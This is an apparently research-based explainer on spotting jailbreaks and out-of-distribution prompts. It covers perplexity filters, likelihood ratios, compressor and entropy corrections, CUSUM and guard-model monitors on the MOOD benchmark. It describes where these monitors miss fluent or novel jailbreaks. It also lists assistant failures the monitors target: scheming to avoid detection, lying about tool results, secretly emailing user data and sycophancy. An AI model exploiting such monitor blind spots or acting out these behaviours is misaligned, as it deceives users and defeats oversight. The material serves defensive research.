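An attacker who can copy a fluent jailbreak from a public forum also needs little extra effort. But developers can collect the same prompts and train their models to refuse them, which may partly explain why four of the six models in the audit refused all 100. A perplexity filter can therefore stop unreadable strings while refusal training covers well-known fluent prompts. A fluent jailbreak that is new to the developers could still get past both.

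## Can the score be corrected for predictability?

The score can be partly corrected for predictability. Several methods compare a text's loss with an estimate of what it should be, which can stop repetitive text from looking normal or random booking references from looking strange. The estimate can come from familiar texts, a second model, a file compressor or the scoring model's own uncertainty. The best results on text come from comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model, but this works only for a fairly narrow domain.

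### Flagging low losses as well as high ones

A typicality test flags a text whose loss is far from normal in either direction. For a batch of M inputs, Nalisnick and colleagues compute:

`deviation = | (1/M) · Σ loss(x_m) − H |`

H is the average loss on familiar data. The threshold is the value that 99% of deviations from H fell below, across many batches of M inputs drawn from familiar data that the model hadn't trained on.

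In the four-symbol example, familiar text has an expected loss of 1.75 bits. "Always A" deviates from this by 0.75 bits and the equal mix of symbols by 0.5, so the test ranks "always A" as stranger than the equal mix, which agrees with their KL divergences. "Always D" deviates most, by 1.25 bits. But the source that never produces D has a deviation of zero, so the test does not detect it.

The published experiments used images, and small batches gave weak results. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images, every batch of ten, and about 1% of familiar batches. With a PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing, it flagged only 1% of batches of 25 pictures of letters, because the letters had almost the same losses as the clothing. An ordinary t-test on the average losses flagged 44% of the pairs of house numbers. Most of the benefit therefore seems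 to come from checking for unusually low losses as well as unusually high ones, which doesn't require the theory of typical sets.

The tokens in a prompt correspond to the images in a batch. Suppose token losses vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 nats, and the operator accepts 1% false alarms. If a prompt comes from a source whose expected loss is 1 nat below normal, the test would flag it about 6% of the time at 10 tokens and 78% of the time at 100. Length helps less if ordinary prompts differ in expected loss as much as code and lists of names do.

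The test also flags harmless boilerplate because its loss is very low. This can happen when a guest forwards the hotel's confirmation email or a programmer pastes a software licence. NVIDIA's rule for long, predictable prompts has the same problem.

Flagging both unusually high and unusually low losses makes the detector less sensitive to each. If losses follow a bell curve, a filter that flags only high losses, with a 1% false alarm rate, catches 37% of texts from a source whose average loss is two standard deviations above normal. Splitting the 1% evenly between high and low losses reduces this to 28%.

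Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem object that the test adjusts for the entropy of the familiar data but not for that of the incoming text. If familiar text has an entropy of 3 nats per token and the model fits it perfectly, its average loss is 3 nats per token. Text from an unfamiliar source with an entropy of 1 nat per token and a KL divergence from the model of 2 nats per token has the same average loss.

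### Subtracting the loss of a background model

A likelihood ratio scores the same text with two models, one trained on familiar text and one meant to represent text in general:

`score = loss under the familiar model − loss under the background model`

A high score means that the background model predicts the text better than the familiar model does, or nearly as well. For texts from a source q, the average is:

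`expected score = KL(q‖familiar model) − KL(q‖background model)`

The entropy of q appears in both losses and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that this is why these ratios work. They add that the background model should fit unfamiliar text about as well as familiar text, or better. If it fits unfamiliar text very badly, the subtraction removes the evidence of mismatch along with the entropy.

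Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed their correction for bacterial DNA, a text with four letters. They trained a model on 250-letter sequences from ten classes of bacteria to predict each letter from the ones before it. The unfamiliar sequences came from 60 classes that biologists discovered after 2016. Loss alone gave an AUROC of 62.6%. The loss depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, so an unfamiliar sequence could look normal just because it had the right mix of letters.

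The background model is the same network trained on the same sequences after some letters, usually 10–20%, have been replaced at random. The noise damages the patterns that identify a class of bacteria but preserves more general statistics. The method assumes that each input has a background part and a meaningful part, that the two are independent, and that both models predict the background part equally well. Under these assumptions, the background losses cancel when one model's loss is subtracted from the other's.

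The ratio raised the AUROC on DNA to 75.5%, the best of the methods compared, but still left many errors. On images, with clothing as the familiar data and digits as the unfamiliar data, it raised the AUROC from 8.9% to 99.4%. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of noise using other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, and an operator may have no such examples. They report that simulated unfamiliar data can be used instead.

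### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

An operator who has fine-tuned a model on their own traffic already has the two models needed for a likelihood ratio. The fine-tuned version represents familiar text, and the base version represents everything else people write. Zhang and colleagues tested this with several models, and the table gives their AUROCs for Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned only on the familiar data.

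| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Loss alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | SST-2 film review sentences | 0.9% | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | IMDB film reviews | 77.3% | 100% |
| Assistant requests (SNIPS) | Requests with two other purposes | 94.2% | 99.5% |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | Requests outside its 150 purposes | 82.0% | 91.5% |
| Enron email | Spam | 71.9% | 99.2% |
| SpamAssassin email | Spam | 95.6% | 94.1% |
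| Text messages | Spam | 95.7% | 81.0% |

Both models' losses grow with length, so the ratio also removes most of the length effect behind the failure on newsgroup posts.

The improvement on assistant requests matters more here because those are semantic shifts. On CLINC150, catching 95% of the unfamiliar requests with the ratio still meant flagging 39% of the familiar ones. A method that used the labels of the 150 purposes reached an AUROC of 98.2%. An older ratio method used two much smaller networks, with a background model trained on random combinations of words. It reached 88.3% on the same data, only about three points below the ratio from models with billions more parameters.

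The ratio should also correct the score of the misspelt scarf request. If the misspellings add 39 nats to the loss under both models, the difference between the two losses does not change. But this cancellation also explains the fall in the last row of the table, because the base model predicts misspelt spam badly too. Zhang and colleagues say their method assumes that unfamiliar text is natural language, and that misspelt messages and the header data in SpamAssassin break this assumption. The ratio would probably be a poor filter for unreadable adversarial suffixes for the same reason.

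The ratio also did badly on short questions to specialised chatbots. The team took Llama 2 models that other developers had fine-tuned for maths or law and tried to detect questions from other fields. They computed the ratio on the question, on the model's answer, and on the answer given the question.

| Model's field | Unfamiliar questions | Question | Answer | Answer, given the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
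| Maths | SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 21% | 64% | 74% |
| Maths | BoolQ (yes or no) | 13% | 61% | 75% |
| Maths | PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 97% | 92% | 99% |
| Law | SQuAD 2.0 | 25% | 91% | 39% |
| Law | BoolQ | 39% | 89% | 13% |
| Law | PIQA | 92% | 99% | 0.5% |

On four of the six pairs, the ratio computed on the question did worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how short and uninformative the questions are. Fine-tuning may also contribute, because developers often train such chatbots to predict only the answers, which teaches the model little about which questions are normal.

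Scoring the answer was the only option that beat guessing on every pair. A specialised model's answer can reveal that a question is from outside its field. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, the maths model divided 30 states by 50 and gave the answer as 30. But the operator has to let the model answer before checking, and an AUROC of 61% is little better than chance.

### When the reference is the whole web

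The comparison with a base model suits a narrow domain such as hotel bookings. Suppose a typical booking message has a loss of 3.5 nats per token under the base model and 2.5 under the fine-tuned one. Its score is the fine-tuned loss minus the base loss, or −1. A famous sonnet might have a loss of 0.1 under the base model and 0.2 under the fine-tuned one, for a score of +0.1. The sonnet looks far more normal than the booking if we compare their perplexities under the fine-tuned model (1.2 against 12), but its higher score marks it as stranger, because fine-tuning on bookings did not make it easier to predict.

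An operator who wants to know whether a prompt is unlike anything on the web can't use this comparison. The base model now represents familiar text, so the background model must represent something broader. Zhang and colleagues picture the sentences of one domain as a small set inside human language, and human language as a small set inside all possible strings of characters. In that picture, the next broader set after web text is all possible strings. A background model that treats all strings of the same length as equally likely gives every token the same loss, so subtracting that loss doesn't change how inputs rank. In the four-symbol example, it would take 2 bits off every source, and "always A" would still look the most normal.

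Simpler background models could remove particular distortions. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models (2024)* compares the probability a model gives each token with that token's frequency in a reference collection. This would offset some of the loss from rare words like "garter", but token frequencies don't capture word order. A background model trained on web text with random letter changes, as in the DNA method, would predict misspellings better than the base model does, so the ratio would flag misspelt messages even more readily.

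The objection therefore seems right in practice. The operator would need a model of requests that are plausible but that nobody has made yet, and no collection of text can supply one.

### Subtracting the compressed size

A file compressor can also estimate how predictable an input is, because it stores regular data in fewer bits. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, used this to correct the loss:

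`score = loss in bits − compressed size in bits`

The score divides both terms by the size of the uncompressed input. It is a likelihood ratio with the compressor as the background model, since a compressed size of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L). A compressor adapts to each input, unlike a model that treats all strings alike. An ideal compressor would use exactly the entropy of the source, so the score would be just the KL divergence between the source and the model. The table compares this score with the typicality test on the four-symbol sources, in bits per symbol.

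| Source | Loss | Distance from normal loss | Loss minus ideal compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| All four equally often | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always D | 3 | 1.25 | 3 |
| A, B and C only | 1.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

The ideal compressor also exposes the last source, which the typicality test can't detect.

Correcting the score with real image compressors was enough to reverse the best-known failures. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 8.3% to 95% for house numbers and from 2.4% to 100% for images of a single colour. The correction was less effective when the two sets of images were similarly complex. With another model, PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose only from 52.6% to 53.5% for CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10, and fell from 64.2% to 58.9% for small photographs from ImageNet.

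Serrà and colleagues suggest that a text compressor would work for text, but they didn't test one. A general-purpose compressor predicts English much worse than a language model does, which creates a new problem. The figures below are invented but roughly realistic for 3,000 bytes of text.

| Text | Model's loss (bits per byte) | Compressed size (bits per byte) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 0.9 | 4.0 | −3.1 |
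| One word repeated 500 times | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Random digits | 3.3 | 3.6 | −0.3 |

The repeated word now gets the highest score, so the correction fixes that error. But a list of random booking references scores almost as high, although it may be routine for the hotel. The score mainly measures how much better the language model predicts a text than the compressor does, and the patterns of English don't help the model predict random digits. Short prompts would add another error, because a compressor needs some text before it can find regularities, and its file format takes up space.

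### Subtracting the model's own expected loss

A language model also provides an estimate of predictability at every token, which is its next-token entropy, the loss it expects before the token arrives. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, subtract a multiple of it:

`score_t = loss_t − λ · entropy_t`

The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. With λ = 1, the average score for tokens from a source q, at a position where the model predicts p, is:

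`expected score = KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)`

The correction is exact only if the model is as uncertain as it should be, so that H(p) equals H(q). For a random digit in a booking reference, the loss and the model's entropy are both about 2.3 nats, so the score is about zero and the false alarm disappears. For a word that has already appeared 400 times, the loss and entropy are both close to zero, so the score is too. The repeated text still looks normal, though no longer more normal than everything else.

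*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models (2026)* similarly reports that, in artificial token streams, an output monitor based on the difference between loss and entropy didn't react reliably when the model repeated itself with high confidence. The paper proposes checking for repetition separately. Ke and colleagues handle repetition by averaging their score over only the first occurrence of each token.

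Their question is whether a text was in a model's training data, and several related scores address the same question. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models (2023)* introduced Min-K% Prob, which averages the log probabilities of the least likely 20% of tokens. Its average AUROC was 72%, a 7.4% improvement on perplexity. Min-K%++, its successor, first adjusts each token's log probability by what the model expected. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar (2026)* gives the formula:

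`adjusted score_t = (log p(x_t) − μ_t) / σ_t`

Here μ_t is the average log probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions, which is minus the entropy, and σ_t is the standard deviation of that log probability. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If the less likely token appears, its adjusted score is −3. If the model instead gives one token 0.2 and eight others 0.1 each, any of those eight would score −0.5. The loss is 2.3 nats in both cases, but the adjusted score is much lower when the model was confident of a different token. If all the options are equally likely, as with a random digit, σ_t is zero and the score is undefined, so a program needs a rule for that case.

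These scores might help detect unfamiliar prompts, but their published results don't show it. A training-data detector should separate a sentence the model has seen from a close paraphrase it hasn't, while an OOD detector should treat the two alike. Almost no ordinary prompt appears word for word in the training data, so its absence doesn't make it OOD. The published results also partly depend on differences in kind between the seen and unseen text. *Gap-K% (2026)* explains that one common test, WikiMIA, separates Wikipedia pages about events by date, and that another, MIMIR, is harder because its two groups of text are designed to differ as little as possible.

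Binoculars, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues introduced in 2024 to detect machine-written text, applies a similar correction with two models. It divides a text's mean token loss under one model by a cross-loss, the average loss that one model would give to the tokens the other predicts. This addresses what they call the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot to write about a capybara astrophysicist, the result has a high perplexity when a detector scores it without the prompt, so it looks human-written. But the strange topic also raises the cross-loss. If an ordinary machine-written paragraph has a mean loss of 2 and a cross-loss of 2.5, and the capybara paragraph has 3.2 and 4, both have a ratio of 0.8.

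Binoculars does nearly the opposite of what an OOD detector should do. It is meant to cancel the effect of the astrophysicist capybara, which is what makes the text unusual. An operator who used the score on prompts would also tend to flag the ones that people wrote themselves.

### Adding up small increases in uncertainty

Another approach looks for a change within a prompt. The running total that Alshaalan and Rodrigues keep of a prompt's next-token entropies follows a CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule, which engineers developed to notice small, lasting changes in a process. For each token of the user's message, the program converts the entropy into a standard score, z, and then updates the total, W:

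`z_t = (entropy_t − m) / s`

`W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + z_t − k)`

The value m is the median entropy on the system prompt, and s is 1.4826 times the median distance from m. For values that follow a bell curve, s equals the standard deviation. A higher value of the constant k, called the slack, makes the total fall back faster, but k is zero in the main tests. When the total reaches a threshold, the program raises an alarm and estimates that the suffix began just after the total was last at zero.

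Alshaalan and Rodrigues use a threshold of 43.9 for Llama 2 7B on their conference poster. A single position with a standard score of 6 would leave the total far below that threshold, and a few below-average values would bring it back to zero. But if a suffix raised the standard score to 0.9 at every position, the total would reach the threshold after 49 tokens, even though no single value looked unusual.

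The table compares the rule with the best window length for each model, on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 67%.

| Model | F1, windowed perplexity | F1, CUSUM | AUROC, windowed perplexity | AUROC, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 74% | 82% | 77% | 88% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74% | 80% | 78% | 87% |
| Vicuna 7B | 77% | 77% | 85% | 82% |
| Vicuna 13B | 77% | 80% | 84% | 85% |
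| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 85% | 91% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80% | 85% | 85% | 91% |

Most of the gain seems to come from the running total rather than from entropy. With Llama 2 7B, the same rule gave an F1 of 87% when applied to token losses and 82% when applied to entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt provides a baseline for entropy but, in their view, not for token losses.

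CUSUM's advantage over the best windows disappeared on new kinds of attack. When the threshold was set without one family of attacks and then tested on that family, the average F1 was 45–49% for CUSUM and 47–51% for the best windows. Both ranges are low partly because each test included all the harmless prompts but few attacks.

In a separate test on known attacks and harmless prompts of similar perplexity, CUSUM caught 84% of the attacks but also flagged 29% of the harmless prompts. It flagged only 18% of harmless prompts chosen to have about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks, while the filter with 15-token windows flagged 99% of them. This suggests that CUSUM corrects for some ordinary unpredictability.

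The reduction in calls to Llama Guard also depends on the threshold. The reductions of 42% and 34% come from the threshold that cut the most calls without lowering the rounded F1. At the threshold with the highest F1, the reductions were 22% and 17%.

Long prompts can also cause false alarms by chance. Suppose the standard scores of a harmless prompt vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With no slack, the running total would almost never reach 43.9 in 100 tokens, but it would in about a third of 1,000-token prompts. A slack of 0.5 would prevent nearly all of these alarms, but in the main tests it lowered the F1 on all six models and made CUSUM worse than the best windows on both Vicuna models.

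The rule also looks only for increases. A prompt that repeats one word lowers the model's entropy, so the total stays near zero.

### New requests with ordinary token statistics

Suppose the hotel's booking assistant receives three messages, and treat each word as one token.

- "Please cancel my booking for Friday night" is routine.
- "Please cancel Okonkwo's booking for Friday night" is also routine.
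- "Please cancel every booking for Friday night" is something no guest has asked before, and the assistant shouldn't do it.

Suppose the six words that the three messages share have a total loss of 13.5 nats under the fine-tuned model, and that "my" adds 0.5 nats, "Okonkwo's" 8.5 and "every" 6. The mean losses per word are then 2.0, 3.1 and 2.8 nats. If the normal mean is 2, both perplexity and a typicality test rank the message with "Okonkwo's" as more unusual than the one with "every", which would empty the hotel.

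The ratio does better. Suppose fine-tuning lowered the loss on "my" and each of the shared words by 1 nat, left the surname unchanged, and raised the loss on "every" from 4 to 6 because guests rarely use it in this position. The total scores are then −7 for "my", −6 for the surname and −4 for "every", so the new request scores highest. But mentioning a lost passport or a wedding cake could easily shift a request's total by more than 3 nats, so no practical threshold would separate the new request from requests like these.

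Next-token entropy is even less informative. The model's entropy before the third word depends only on "Please cancel", so it is the same in all three messages. The word "every" can change the running total only by changing the model's uncertainty about later words, and "booking for Friday night" is about as predictable after "every" as after "my".

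## What does perplexity add to a safety classifier?

Adding perplexity to a guard model helps it catch some kinds of unsafe conversation that were missing from its training data, mainly jailbreaks, scheming and flattery. On the MOOD benchmark, it raised average recall from 38.8% to 43.1% at the same false-alarm rate on familiar conversations. It didn't help detect assistants that lie about using tools, and it caused more false alarms on harmless conversations in an unfamiliar language.

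### Unsafe or unfamiliar

A guard model is trained on labelled examples to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, while an out-of-distribution score measures only how unfamiliar a conversation is. Using both may help because a guard model can be wrong with high confidence about a conversation unlike its training data.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Suppose every function call (a command an assistant uses to operate another program) in a guard model's training data succeeds, and every conversation containing one is labeled "safe". The guard may learn that function calls are safe. If a call later fails and the assistant tells the user it worked, the guard may miss the lie, while an OOD detector might react to the unfamiliar error.

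*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the simpler example of a model trained only to tell cats from dogs, which may classify an aeroplane as a cat with high confidence.

### How MOOD tests unfamiliar failures

Developers have trained existing guard models on vast safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure those datasets don't cover. Even if researchers found one, developers would probably train the next models on it. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a dataset that leaves out several known failures.

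The guard's training set has 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants. A language model wrote answers with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another model scored the harm to sort them into safe and unsafe. The benchmark then tests seven failures that the training set excludes:

- Jailbreaks (583 conversations), including requests in cipher.
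- False claims about tools (1,458), such as saying that a failed function call succeeded.
- Hidden tool use (1,488), such as secretly emailing a user's data to someone else.
- Insecure code (1,998), where the assistant writes programs with security holes.
- Scheming (1,006), where the assistant's visible reasoning reveals a harmful plan and an intention to avoid detection.
- Extreme sycophancy (2,203), where the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
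- Controlling answers (1,499), which subtly push the user towards harmful actions.

The last three sets use ordinary prompts with unusual answers, while the prompts in the other four are unusual too. As a check, a language model judged whether sampled conversations had each set's defining property. It found the property in at least 92.8% of the test conversations and at most 7.8% of the training conversations. Most of the training matches were errors by the judge.

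### Combining the two scores

To compute the perplexity score, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict both the user's and the assistant's messages in the training set's safe conversations.

They also tested Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations f (the numbers a model computes while reading it) lie from their average μ on safe conversations. It gives more weight to differences in directions where safe conversations vary little, using their covariance matrix Σ:

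`distance = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )`

The monitor adds the guard's score to a multiple of the OOD score:

`combined score = guard score + λ · OOD score`

The weight λ is the largest value that doesn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. This rule uses no examples of the seven held-out failures. The team set the alarm threshold so that 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22, would exceed it.

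Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 4. A jailbreak written in cipher, with a guard score of 1 and a perplexity of 40, gets a combined score of 5, which triggers the alarm. A harmless message in a rare language, with a guard score of −4 and a perplexity of 90, also gets 5. A high enough perplexity can therefore trigger an alarm even when the guard rates a conversation as very safe.

### What the detectors caught

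The table shows recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google with 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
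| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling answers | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper's main averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard catches well. Excluding them lowers recall by about seven points for every monitor, but slightly increases the gains from OOD detection.

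Perplexity helped most with jailbreaks, where adding it to the classifier caught about 86 more of the 583. Some of these may have used ciphers, which make text hard to predict, but the paper doesn't break the result down by type of jailbreak.

An operator could get a similar gain by accepting more false alarms. The guard alone had an average recall of 44.1% when the threshold was set to flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%. Adding perplexity at that setting raised recall to 48.2%. Combining five guard models instead of adding perplexity gave no benefit, because their scores were too similar.

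Feng and colleagues looked at the perplexity of individual tokens to explain the failures on tool use. In a sycophantic conversation, many of the flattering words had high perplexity. In a conversation where the user asked for a pizza and the assistant called a mortgage calculator, only a few tokens did, and averaging over the conversation hid them. Windowed perplexity might have caught more of these cases, but they didn't test it.

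Adding perplexity reduced recall on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 0.1%, which averaging may not fully explain. Function definitions and commands follow a rigid format, so conversations with hidden tool use may have had lower perplexity than ordinary chat. The combined score would then have made them look safer.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless input. The guard alone flagged none. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added, 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added, and 97.8% with both.

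Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference data for Mahalanobis distance cut its false alarm rate to 7.6%, while average recall on the unsafe test sets stayed at 44.8%. The team concludes that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have checked that the conversations are harmless. This is encouraging, but 7.6% is still far above the 1% target, and an operator would have to find and check examples of each new kind of harmless traffic. The team didn't try the same correction for perplexity.

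MOOD also contains no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so the guard's perfect result could mean that it recognises safe Swahili or that it rarely flags anything in Swahili. The test also doesn't measure whether the 20 added examples would make harmful Swahili conversations harder to detect.

### A larger guard or more training data

The benefit of perplexity varied between models. The table shows average recall over all eight unsafe test sets for two families of open-weight models.

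| Base model | Guard alone | With perplexity | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 32.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 35.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 41.4% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 34.6% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 43.1% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 40.6% | 40.8% |

The smallest Qwen monitor slightly outperformed a guard about 20 times its size when it used both detectors (36.7% against 36.0%), but it reached only 32.1% with perplexity alone. The combined monitor needs a second 1.5-billion-parameter model to compute perplexity, but the two models together are less than a tenth of the guard's size.

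This result depends heavily on the scheming conversations, where the small guard already beat the large one without any OOD detector (35.8% against 24.8%). On the other six held-out failures, the large guard averaged 29.1% recall, against 27.6% for the small monitor with both detectors.

With Gemma 2 27B, perplexity added only 0.2 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained this model poorly, because they used the same training settings for every model size.

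They also tested whether more varied training data would help. For each held-out failure, they trained a Gemma 2 9B guard on the original data plus the other six failures. These guards averaged 51.8% recall on the failure left out of their training, well above the 39.2% from adding both OOD detectors to the original guard. Some of this gain probably came from similarities between test sets, such as the two that involve tools. Recall on insecure code was still only 1.9%.

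The team didn't add OOD detectors to these better-trained guards, so the results don't show how much perplexity would add to a commercial guard model, which has been trained on many more kinds of failure.

### New to the guard but not to the base model

The seven failures are missing from the data Feng and colleagues used for fine-tuning, but not necessarily from the base models' pretraining data, which probably included plenty of flattery, insecure code and function calls. The team acknowledges this but argues that guard models learn which behaviour counts as unsafe mainly after pretraining.

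That makes MOOD a reasonable test of how guard models handle unfamiliar failures, but a harder test for perplexity, because a model fine-tuned on safe conversations can still predict computer code. A failure that was also rare in pretraining might have higher perplexity and be easier to catch.

MOOD may also make OOD detection look better at recognising harm than it is. Every flagged conversation in an unsafe set counts as a success, even if only its format is unusual. In the scheming set, for example, the assistant writes out its private reasoning before answering. A harmless conversation with visible reasoning might look just as unfamiliar, but the benchmark doesn't test this because its only harmless unfamiliar material is Swahili.

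*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats safety itself as OOD detection. Its system learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags any prompt whose embeddings are too unusual. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the system had a false positive rate of 2.0% when catching 95% of the harmful examples, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. But the safe prompts in this test came from the same collections as the training data, so the system could have done well by recognising tweets. On OR-Bench, which measures wrongful refusals, the paper reports 75% fewer than traditional methods. Even so, a system that treats unusual prompts as threats cannot recognise a new request as harmless.

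### Novelty scores in working systems

Some operators may use perplexity instead of a safety classifier. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents its perplexity rules as a fast, low-compute alternative to having a language model check every prompt. An operator who makes that swap loses the check that could catch fluent harmful requests.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu et al., 2025) uses an OOD score to decide when to retrain a guard model. In the paper's tests, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12% when the prompts were encoded in Base64. The paper's own guard, built on GPT-2, uses Mahalanobis distance to flag unfamiliar prompts and then trains on them. It detected 95.5% of new jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks.

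This approach can fail when harmful content looks ordinary. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past Sangfor's commercial guardrail. Its OOD detector never flagged two of them, misinformation about territorial sovereignty and misinformation that could cause physical harm, so AdaptiveGuard never learned to block them. Its F1 scores on these were 19% and 70%. Sangfor's guardrail scored about 99% on both after training on examples of them.

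Sangfor's system uses a different novelty score to find such gaps. It represents each conversation as an embedding φ(x) and averages its distance to the 10 most similar training conversations:

`novelty(x) = (1/10) · Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]`

The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile for the training data and groups similar ones together. Once a group reaches 30 conversations, staff decide whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change in use or noise. After each retraining, the system recalculates the threshold so that topics the guard has learned no longer count as new.

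In this design, the novelty score doesn't block anyone, so a sudden increase in Swahili messages would produce a group for staff to review instead of thousands of refusals. But a new harm can get through at least 30 times before anyone reviews it. Ming and colleagues say customers are the main source of reports about new harmful categories, and they don't say how many categories the novelty score found first.

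Perplexity could help choose messages for such a review, but it couldn't group them by topic.

### Agents and changing models

Classifiers trained on one set of AI agents can also fail on another. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors to recognise agents that had followed an attacker's hidden instructions. On a second benchmark, the detectors did no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 47–52%. AlignmentCheck, a language model prompted to judge whether an agent's actions pursue a goal the user didn't set, reached an AUROC of 93% without training on either benchmark. If only 2% of sessions contained an attack, most of its alerts would still be false.

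For agents, unfamiliar tools are one kind of novelty that is easy to measure without perplexity. Abbasi and colleagues measured the share of tool calls that used a tool from the training data. When this share fell below about 50%, the ranking of the detectors reversed. An operator could use this share to decide when to stop relying on a trained detector, although an unfamiliar tool is not itself a sign of an attack.

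Adding another classifier doesn't necessarily solve the problem of out-of-distribution inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, complement language-model classifiers in detecting cyber misuse, but both had trouble with inputs unlike their training data.

Updating the protected model can also disrupt a monitor that reads its activations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested ways to detect when an update has made a probe's old threshold unreliable. A general check for distribution shift caught most of the damaging updates but also flagged about half of the harmless ones. Measuring the false positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts also caught most of the damaging updates, and it directly shows how many ordinary users the old threshold would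 now affect.
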